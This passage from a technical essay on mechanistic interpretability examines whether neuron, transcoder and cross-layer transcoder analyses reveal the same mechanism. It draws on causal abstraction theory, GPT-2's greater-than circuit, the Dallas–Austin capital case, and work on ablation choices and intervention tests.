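$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, for example, this feature is active only when the first three entries add up to more than 2.5. On $p$ they add up to 3, so its activation is $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$ and it outputs $p$, which is the correct answer. The ordinary features for those three entries shift slightly so that they stay off on $p$. Training penalises active features, so it favours this arrangement, in which $p$ needs one active feature instead of three. The transcoder has therefore memorised $p$, while the original layer treats it like any other input.

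The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first entry drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. In the transcoder, the memorising feature's activation drops to 0.8, so all three outputs become 0.8 if no other feature switches on. Each of these transcoder outputs depends on all three inputs, rather than only on its own input as in the original layer.

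Olah's remedy targets exactly this. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input, and the remedy adds a penalty for any difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2.$$

Computing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of computation, so in practice one compares how the two respond to a small step in a random direction. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three entries stayed slightly distorted. A transcoder could still satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism by using barely active features with huge weights, since these change the Jacobian a lot but add little to the training loss. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, where neurons that serve several features at once add clutter to the Jacobian. Olah calls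 the note very preliminary, and the example is artificial, but it shows that accurate outputs and readable features don't guarantee the right mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a computation, because each feature can write to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a two-layer network wired by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its eight working first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs that make the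 whole expression true. In effect, it replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the second step.

The training objective encourages such shortcuts because the sparsity penalty for a feature grows with the length of all its output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}\,w$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a total length of $Nw$. For four layers, that is $2w$ against $4w$. Lange and colleagues argue that once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds almost nothing to the penalty. This is their answer to the objection that a shortcut would need too many extra features to lower the penalty overall.

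In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder they trained often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had a fairly even spread. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in a 36-layer model. Their cross-layer transcoder could distribute 360 active features freely across layers, and on average it used 13.8 in layer 3 but only 0.9 in the last layer. Even this transcoder, the best of those they compared, left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Uneven use of layers fits the shortcut theory but doesn't prove it, since some layers may have less to compute. Ameisen and colleagues give a more direct example of a hidden step. On a prompt about capitals, per-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, an interaction missing from the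 cross-layer graph.

Lange and colleagues concede that a lookup table may be feasible only because their toy network has so few inputs. They also suggest penalising each layer's output vector separately, but a reader who tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how the active features were spread. Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two ways of multiplying can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different procedures. The reader's standard is reasonable for someone who wants to predict behaviour, but it is still weak equivalence over a larger set of inputs, so it can't establish that two methods found the same mechanism.

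### Three accounts of greater-than

GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Three teams have studied this ability by analyzing neurons, transcoder features and cross-layer transcoder features. All three used the same network but worded the prompt slightly differently.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) scored the network by the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest, which averaged 81.7%. They then used path patching to trace a circuit, with prompts whose start year was 01 as the corrupted input. When the rest of the network received this corrupted input, the circuit preserved 89.5% of the original score.

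In this circuit, attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where they raise the logit of that year. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raise the logits of the years after it. The layer 11 MLP favours roughly the next 50 years, which seems to limit how long the war can last. The layer 8 MLP works mainly through the later MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues also patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Most made almost no difference, and no single neuron computed greater-than. The formula for $R_c$ shows that none could, because a neuron's activation scales its list of effects $w_c(t)$ without changing the list's shape, and the right shape depends on the start year. For example, the year 40 should be raised when the start year is 1732 and lowered when it is 1750. Adding up the effects of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of greater-than, and adding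 more neurons made it sharper. Hanna and colleagues still could not rule out that the MLPs hold a memorised list of which years are later than which.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder. On one prompt, the important features in that layer got their input through head 1 of layer 9, which is also in the neuron-based circuit. The team then ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and examined the features whose activation varied most. The top three each responded to a range of start years and raised the logits of the years that followed.

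They also tested how many units each method needed by keeping the $k$ most variable features or neurons in MLP 10 and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons on the score Hanna and colleagues used. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the features' score. That feature raised all years about equally, which doesn't help separate later years from earlier ones. Without it, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original performance, though never all of it.

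Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, 49,152 for each of the 12 layers, of which about 79 were active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%. The team built an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten highest logits. They then varied the start year and computed each feature's direct effect on every possible end year, as Hanna and colleagues had done for neurons. Some of the features they picked out were:

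| Feature | Start years that activate it | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all, with little variation | above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | only 11 | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | the same low range |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 475549 | some years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

Feature 425104 contributed the most to the logit of 18. It barely depends on the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another top feature promotes years above about 15 in much the same way, and a third promotes multiples of five. On ordinary text, the parity feature (399423) responds to contrasts, such as the "and" in "pros and cons".

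### Which roles match

The neuron and transcoder accounts agree on the broad roles. In both, head 1 of layer 9 supplies the start year to MLP 10, which then makes later years more likely. Neither team paired particular features with particular neurons, so the accounts agree only at the level of groups of units. The agreement is also approximate, because the transcoder only partly reproduces what MLP 10 does for the task.

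The cross-layer account is harder to judge, partly because Goodfire overstated what individual neurons do when it compared the features with them. It describes three of the neurons as showing clear greater-than behaviour, but Hanna and colleagues say that no single neuron does. No single cross-layer feature could have computed greater-than either. Goodfire added up the vectors that a feature writes to the later layers and multiplied the sum by the feature's activation, so the start year can change only the strength of the feature's effects. Goodfire also saw the vertical stripes in both sets of heat maps as a similarity, but any unit with a fixed list of effects would produce such stripes, so they are not evidence of a shared role. A fairer comparison would add up the top features and check whether the sum has a cutoff that moves with the start year.

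The activations do differ. A feature with nearly constant activation can push the network towards late years in general, but it can't help place the cutoff. Such features may have ranked so high because they were selected using only one prompt. When the start year is 11, "promotes years above 12" and "promotes years after the start year" describe almost the same behaviour, so the selection couldn't separate them. Selecting on that prompt would also favour features specific to start years near 11. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might remove the distractors and leave a circuit closer to the original.

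The parity and multiple-of-five features have no counterpart in the neuron account, but the teams measured different things. Goodfire looked for features that raise particular logits, and the parity feature ranked sixth for the logit of 20. A preference for even years helps explain why the network favours 20 over 19 or 21, but it would hardly affect the score Hanna and colleagues used, because even years fall on both sides of the cutoff. Their method would probably have missed a parity neuron even if MLP 10 contained one.

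GPT-2's probabilities for end years fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year, and MLP 11 seems to be partly responsible. Feature 402486 promotes low years, which Goodfire calls seemingly incorrect, but it could be contributing to this drop by favouring low end years after low start years.

The features' locations also don't match the original circuit well. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8, and if the numbers run consecutively through the layers, all nine features it describes individually are in layers 7 to 9. Features in layer 8 cannot receive input from head 1 of layer 9, because that head acts later. They could get the start year from the earlier heads in the original circuit, but according to Hanna and colleagues, MLP 8 has only a small direct effect on the answer. The computation attributed to the cross-layer features may therefore happen in MLPs 9 and 10, which is the kind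 of shortcut that Lange and colleagues describe.

Goodfire mainly doubts logit attribution, the method behind the heat maps. Feature 349410 affects the logits only when the start year is 11, yet in ordinary text it is active before many numbers under 30. Conversely, feature 425104 seems to pick out the larger years in a passage of ordinary text, but its heat map barely depends on the start year. Goodfire says the reason for these discrepancies is unclear, but speculates that logit attribution misses interactions because it treats each feature in isolation. It adds that a method designed for transformers may not work for features that write to several layers.

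GPT-2's mistakes are a sharper test of whether these roles match. Hanna and colleagues found that the network uses the same circuit when it wrongly predicts later years after "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY is any two digits and earlier years would be correct. If the transcoder features play the same role as that circuit, they should also be active on these prompts and promote the same wrong years.

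## Same causal graph once details are merged

The neuron and transcoder accounts of greater-than matched only when whole groups of units counted as one part. The causal-graph criterion makes this kind of grouping a rule. Two descriptions show the same mechanism if their causal graphs match after the finer details are merged. The result depends on which merges are allowed, and the theory of causal abstraction partly answers that question.

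### What counts as a merge

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations, and a short program can be one too. Running the model means computing all the variables in order. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant before the run.

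Let $L$ be a detailed model and $H$ a coarser one. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if two maps connect them. The first, $\tau$, translates states, so it takes values for the variables of $L$ and returns values for the variables of $H$. The second, $\omega$, translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, the maps must satisfy

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

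One can intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result into the coarse model's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the coarse model with it. Both procedures must give the same result.

In the most common version, constructive abstraction, each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables, and its value depends only on that group. The coarse model ignores any detailed variables that belong to no group. Interventions set a whole group at once.

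Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology: given two pairs of objects, decide whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes $B_1$ (does the first pair match?) and $B_2$ (does the second?), then checks whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$. They build a small network that represents $B_1$ with two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, instead of one. Both units are zero if the objects in the first pair match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so $B_1$ is true when the two units are equal.

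The two-unit network, where $y = a + b$, can be simplified in the same way by merging $a$ and $b$ into one variable $t = a + b$, which gives the coarse model $y = t$. On an input where $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, changing the pair to $(0, 1)$ makes the network output 1. This pair corresponds to $t = 1$, and setting $t$ to 1 directly in the coarse model also gives $y = 1$. Setting $a$ alone to 0 has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the resulting $t$ would depend on $b$.

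The report in terms of $s$ and $d$ gives the same coarse model, with $t = \sqrt{2}\,s$ and $d$ left over. The two reports meet the causal-graph criterion if it requires only that some coarser causal model abstracts both.

### How much merging is too much

They pass too easily, because the variable $t$ is the output under another name and any other mechanism for addition would yield it too. A network that looked up every sum in a stored table would also reduce to $t \to y$ if everything between input and output were merged into one variable with the value of the resulting output. One more merge removes $t$ and leaves "input causes output". At that point the criterion tests only whether the outputs match, which is weak equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense.

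Sun and Toneva prove a general version of this. Any two circuits with the same outputs share the trivial abstraction "input causes output". They also share a finer model, built by running both circuits side by side and averaging their outputs. If each circuit contains a variable that does nothing, an invertible relabelling turns one circuit into the other. This works because a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so the idle variable can store the rest of the circuit.

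So the shared graph has to keep the intermediate steps that the explanation is about. Flanagan's two procedures show a more useful merge. One adds $n$ to a product, and the other adds $2n$ and then subtracts $n$. Both reduce to a graph in which $n$ determines a product $P$, and $n$ and $P$ together determine the answer. The merge removes only the intermediate step that uses $2n$. If someone sets $P$ to 0 on input 6, both procedures return 6, as the shared graph predicts. Buller called the two procedures incompatible hypotheses, and they are if the first one rules out any additional steps. As causal models, though, the first is a coarser description of the second.

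Even with this requirement, sharing a coarser graph is not transitive. Suppose one description reports two intermediate steps, $p$ and then $q$, a second reports only $p$, and a third only $q$. The first shares a coarser graph with each of the others, but the second and third may share only the graph "input causes output". Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the coarse graph in advance and checking whether each description reduces to it.

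*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines which changes of basis preserve causal abstractions. It divides a model's variables into blocks and considers every constructive abstraction in which each coarse variable corresponds to one block. It proves that an invertible change of coordinates preserves all of these abstractions exactly when it consists of a change within each block, possibly followed by a reordering of the coordinates. A change that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

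This settles the status of the two reports. If $a$ and $b$ are separate blocks, switching to $s$ and $d$ mixes them. The intervention "set $a$ to 0" becomes

$$s \leftarrow \frac{s-d}{2}, \qquad d \leftarrow \frac{d-s}{2},$$

which no longer sets anything to a fixed value, since the new values depend on the old ones. If $a$ and $b$ form one block, the switch happens inside it and every abstraction survives.

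The theorem covers only invertible changes. Sparse autoencoders only approximate the activations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that moving from neurons to autoencoder features is harmless.

It is also unclear whether constructive abstraction is the right standard. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stricter notion that compares the results of interventions, as constructive abstraction does, but also requires each function in the coarse model to correspond to a particular piece of the detailed model. They leave open how often typical examples would meet this requirement.

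### Equivalence through shared implementations

Under Sun and Toneva's own definition, two interpretations are equivalent if and only if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. An implementation is a detailed model that the interpretation abstracts. The definition therefore works from coarse to detailed, the opposite direction from merging details.

The formal definition starts from one circuit $K$ and two interpretations of it. The variables of $K$ stay fixed while the functions between them vary, which amounts to varying the weights. The variants that the first interpretation still abstracts form one set, and those that the second still abstracts form another. The distance between the interpretations is the Hausdorff distance between these sets, which is the greatest distance from a variant in either set to the nearest variant in the other. Because both interpretations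 are of the same circuit, the definition fits two methods applied to one network.

This criterion also distinguishes the two reports on $y = a + b$, which a common coarser graph does not. Suppose a variant of the network has $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ on the input where the original has 3 and 1. The sum $s$ is still 4, so the variant implements "$s$ alone drives the output", but it doesn't implement the report that gives $a$ and $b$ separately. The two reports are therefore not equivalent, because the one about $s$ allows a variant that the other rules out. Once the report about $s$ also specifies $d$, every variant that fits one report fits the other.

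Whether two methods found the same mechanism still depends on which translations between detailed and coarse variables one allows. If the interpretation is $K$ itself and only one translation is allowed, only $K$ implements it. At the other extreme, every circuit with the right outputs implements the interpretation "input causes output".

Sun and Toneva's graded score for pairs of networks on indirect object identification averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

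### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted translation can map any neural network to any algorithm, so finding such a match is uninformative.

Their theorem concerns alignment maps, which here are invertible functions that rewrite each layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. Researchers assign some entries of the list to each variable in a proposed algorithm. To test the algorithm, they replace those entries with their values on another input, convert the list back into activations, and let the network run on. If the output is always what the algorithm predicts for the same swap, the algorithm abstracts the network, at least for swaps between real inputs. The theorem has five premises:

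1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output. This can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.
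4. The network has enough room, in the right order, to give each variable in the algorithm a place of its own.
5. The network solves the task.

It follows that some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. None of the premises concerns how the network solves the task, so the conclusion holds for every algorithm that solves the task and fits inside the network.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. By premise 2, the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. By premise 3, there are always activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts after a swap, and the inverse map can pick them.

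The two-unit network is small enough to show this happening. Take a roundabout algorithm for addition that first computes $u = a + b^3$ and then $y = u - b^3 + b$. The network never computes $u$. But the map

$$\varphi(a, b) = (a + b^3,\; b)$$

is invertible, and it makes the algorithm look right. On the input with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, $u$ is 4. Replace it with its value on an input where $a = b = 2$, which is 10. The algorithm now predicts $10 - 1 + 1 = 10$. Converting $(10, 1)$ back into activations gives $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, and the network duly outputs 10. Every other swap works as well.

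Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. For indirect object identification, their algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's top answer is the one the algorithm predicts. Accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models, which have learned nothing. These models violate premise 5, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The ability to do the task must have come from the map and its training.

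In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most powerful map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

A map that exists can still be hard to find. On the task with two pairs of objects, one of the proposed algorithms copied the first object into its internal variable. Even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy for this algorithm, apparently because the maps were too small.

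The result resembles older arguments in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Max Newman raised a closely related objection in 1928 to the idea that science tells us only about structure. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same type because it holds even under the causal requirements that were supposed to block the old ones.

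### Limiting the map

The obvious response is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. Geiger and colleagues justify this by arguing that if a variable can be read off linearly, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. They also cite a network trained on the two-pair task, in which researchers could not match groups of neurons to the two-step algorithm, but rotating the activations of a layer was enough to reveal it.

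However, linearity isn't guaranteed. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a non-linear way, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear variable of this kind. A linear map can also be contrived. If the roundabout algorithm used $5b$ in place of $b^3$, its map would be linear, and only restricting maps to rotations would exclude it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that, in practice, linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed variable.

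Another option is to allow complex maps but report their complexity alongside their accuracy. Researchers who trained probes to read properties from activations had the same debate years earlier and never agreed on how to weigh one against the other. Sutter and colleagues don't propose a way either. They lean towards linear representations because the accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's ability, but admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even these maps had partly learned the task.

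Geiger and colleagues prefer to require generalisation. They accept that a contrived map gives real control over the network, so they are willing to call the result an implementation in a minimal sense, but they deny that it must explain much. An explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who uses the two-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows, provided they can tell up from down. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps for indirect object identification did badly on names absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anybody could learn it from limited data.

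This reply is the most useful for comparing two methods because researchers can act on it. They can fit the translation from each description to the shared graph on some prompts, then test it on others. Passing that test isn't sufficient, because the map for the roundabout algorithm works on every possible input and would always pass. The test rules out maps that have memorised their training data, but a compact, contrived map can still pass, and the only objection to it is that it computes something the network doesn't. A claim that two descriptions share a causal graph therefore needs both a limit on the maps and a test on new inputs.

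### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known case in which two explanatory bases seem to give the same graph uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets to "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build an attribution graph for the prompt, then manually grouped features with related meanings into "supernodes". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin".

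They then intervened on the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce words that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects.

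Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the case study without a transcoder. They worked with the MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a question worded slightly differently. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. From these they selected by hand 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues:

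| Group | Neurons | Some of what they respond to or promote | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | one is specific to Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | 6 | one concerns statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | 2 | | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | all four descriptions mention "capital" | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | one concerns words ending in "un" | yes |

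Steering here means multiplying all the activations in a group by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the model still answered with state capitals, but those of other states.

The two graphs match only after their components are merged into groups. The component criterion cannot apply, because the neurons belong to Llama and the features describe Claude. Nobody has paired individual neurons with individual features by role either, and some of the neurons would be odd matches, since neither of the two "Dallas" neurons seems to be specifically about Dallas.

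That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people did the merging in both studies and the second team knew the first team's categories. The six groups also leave out the other 234 neurons. The prompt nearly determines the categories as well, since anyone asked to guess the steps between "Dallas" and "Austin" would probably name Texas and capitals. The interventions are much stronger evidence, because the labels did not guarantee that suppressing two neurons called "Texas" would produce the capitals of other states.

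The arrows between groups must match too. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route through Texas coexists with a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Merging can hide a variable inside a group, but it cannot delete an arrow between two groups that remain. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" while holding the Texas step fixed would not change the answer in a pure chain, but it might if there is a shortcut. A diagram of the six groups without the shortcut is therefore a different causal model, and checking only whether both graphs contain a "Texas" node would miss the difference.

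Because the comparison is between two networks, even a perfect match would suggest only that Claude and Llama solve the problem in similar ways. It couldn't show that transcoders and neurons reveal the same mechanism when applied to the same network.

### Two bases in one network

A third model, also studied with transcoder features, has the same two routes. In a joint report published on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a transcoder graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and the graph also shows shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

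The joint report covers one comparison within a single network, Goodfire's study of greater-than in GPT-2, and describes the result as "somewhat different" from the original circuit. By the causal-graph criterion, the two accounts agree on something like "the start year activates MLP units, which promote later years", which is only slightly more informative than "input causes output". They differ at the next level of detail, since the features don't appear to be where the original circuit would place them. The joint report attributes part of the difference to the sparsity of transcoders, which encourages features that respond to a narrow range of years.

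Addition may be a harder case. Other researchers have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. According to the joint report, training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a structure like a helix into pieces. A graph for one prompt also records only one run, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes $x + y$. If merging the lookup features over many prompts recovered a helix, which it might, the two accounts would share an informative graph. Otherwise, the only graph they share might be one in which two numbers cause their sum.

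Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". With their better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features. This is good evidence that neurons are a workable basis. But the comparison measured the circuits' size and performance, and two small, faithful circuits can still have different causal graphs.

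The Dallas prompt would be a good next test. One team could trace it in Llama with neurons and another with transcoder features, each grouping its units without seeing the other's labels. Both would then try to replace Texas with California. If the two replacements had the same effect on the later groups and on the answer, including for cities that neither team had used to form its groups, the shared graph would depend much less on how the teams chose to group their units.

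## Same effects of interventions

The intervention criterion compares predictions about changes made inside the network. The test suggested for the Dallas prompt applies this criterion by having two teams replace Texas with California in the same network and compare the results.

Researchers can run such a comparison in two ways. In an own-terms test, they check each description using only interventions stated in its own variables. For example, one team suppresses its Texas neurons, the other suppresses its Texas features, and each checks its own prediction. In a cross-description test, a researcher takes an intervention stated in one description's variables, works out how it changes the other description's variables, and checks both descriptions' predictions.

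Let $h$ be the network's activations at some layer. The first description has variables $u = \alpha(h)$ and predicts the output $F_1(u)$, and the second has variables $v = \beta(h)$ and predicts $F_2(v)$. An intervention on $u$ changes $h$ to $h'$. The first description passes its own test if the network's output from $h'$ equals $F_1(\alpha(h'))$. The cross-description test also requires the output to equal $F_2(\beta(h'))$ and any later variables in the second description to change as that description predicts.

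Two descriptions can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose two units $a$ and $b$ always carry the same number, and the network outputs the larger, $y = \max(a,b)$. One description is "$y = a$, and $b$ does nothing", and the other is "$y = b$, and $a$ does nothing". If both units are at 3 and researchers raise only $a$ to 5, the output becomes 5. The first description predicts this, but the second predicts 3, because $b$ is still 3. Raising only $b$ to 5 instead confirms the second description and contradicts the first.

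The two Dallas studies each measured the effects of intervening on their own units. Neither could have tested the other's units because they used different networks. The greater-than studies used the same network, but each team still measured the effects of its own units.

Comparing interventions on neurons and transcoder features for greater-than would take some care. A transcoder computes its features from an MLP's input, so zeroing a neuron inside MLP 10 changes the layer's output but leaves its transcoder features unchanged. Subtracting a feature's contribution from the layer's output doesn't correspond to a unique change in the neurons, because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions and many different changes to them produce the same change in the output. A fairer test would intervene earlier in the model, on a component that both descriptions share. For example, one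 could replace the output of head 1 of layer 9 with its value for another start year, then check whether the neurons and the features both change in ways that predict the new answer.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends a related procedure, testing two explanations on the same sampled inputs and interventions and averaging the difference between their scores. This shows which explanation scores higher on average, but not whether the two agree. If each predicts 90% of outcomes correctly, the average difference is zero, yet they could disagree on a fifth of the interventions by failing on different ones.

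### Fixing the set of interventions

In the two-unit network, where $y = a + b$, both full reports pass the cross-description test if researchers may change $(a,b)$ in any way, because $(a,b)$ and $(s,d)$ determine each other.

Interventions are harder to compare if the rules allow changes to only one unit at a time. For instance, deleting $s$ turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, which no single-unit change can do. The nearest substitute is to set $a$ to $-1$. This also brings $s$ and the output to zero, but it changes $d$ from 1.41 to $-1.41$, whereas deleting $s$ leaves $d$ unchanged. The two interventions would therefore look equivalent to someone who checked only the output, but not to someone who also checked $d$.

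Before they compare anything, researchers have to decide which variables an intervention may change, whether it may change several at once, and which values it may set them to.

A set of interventions that is too narrow can also fail to rule out a false description. On inputs where $a$ always equals $b$, the claim that $a$ alone drives the output passes as long as every intervention copies both units from another such input. Copying $a$ alone shows that the claim is false. With $a = 1$ from one input and $b = 3$ from another, the output is 4 instead of the predicted $2a = 2$. A very wide set includes activations that never occur naturally, and a description might fail on those but still be right about how the network handles real text.

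### The kind of ablation

The choice of replacement values matters even when everyone agrees on which components to change. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this for the indirect-object circuit. The original team had replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average over prompts with three different names, and the circuit kept 87% of the network's preference for the right name.

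When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full network's did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from a single other prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. The seven earlier studies they surveyed had each used a different ablation method.

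Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs, at each position, the proportion of previous characters that are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another input therefore doesn't change the output, so a circuit found this way can omit the connection. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so a circuit found by zeroing has to include the connection. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't have a best circuit until someone specifies the ablation method.

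The same thing can happen in the two-unit network. If $a$ is 3 on every input and only $b$ varies, zeroing $a$ lowers the output by 3, but replacing $a$ with its average changes nothing. Whether $a$ belongs to the mechanism depends on whether the mechanism is meant to explain the size of the output or how it varies across inputs. Two methods that use different ablations can therefore return different circuits even though their measurements don't contradict each other.

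Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested the language model Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage and measured the margin, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options. Zeroing the 12 neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it almost unchanged. In other common checks, zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and reduced the margin by 24% on ten new ones.

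Yet replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by at most 1%. The neurons were almost constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. They supply something the model needs to answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris. If one team reported these neurons as the mechanism for recalling capitals and another, using resampled values, left them out, both experiments would be sound, but the first team would have misinterpreted its result.

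### Non-overlapping groups that have the same effect

Yavuz also studied riddles that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba, and the second to the answer, Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the values they take on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the neurons carry the intermediate result, the model should now prefer "Simba". It did, and the same happened for most of the riddles:

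| Model | Riddles where all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Of those, riddles where non-overlapping subsets each flipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The last column comes from testing all 4,096 subsets of each group, where a flip means that the logit for the intermediate answer exceeded the logit for the right one. Yavuz did not check the non-overlapping subsets by letting the model generate text.

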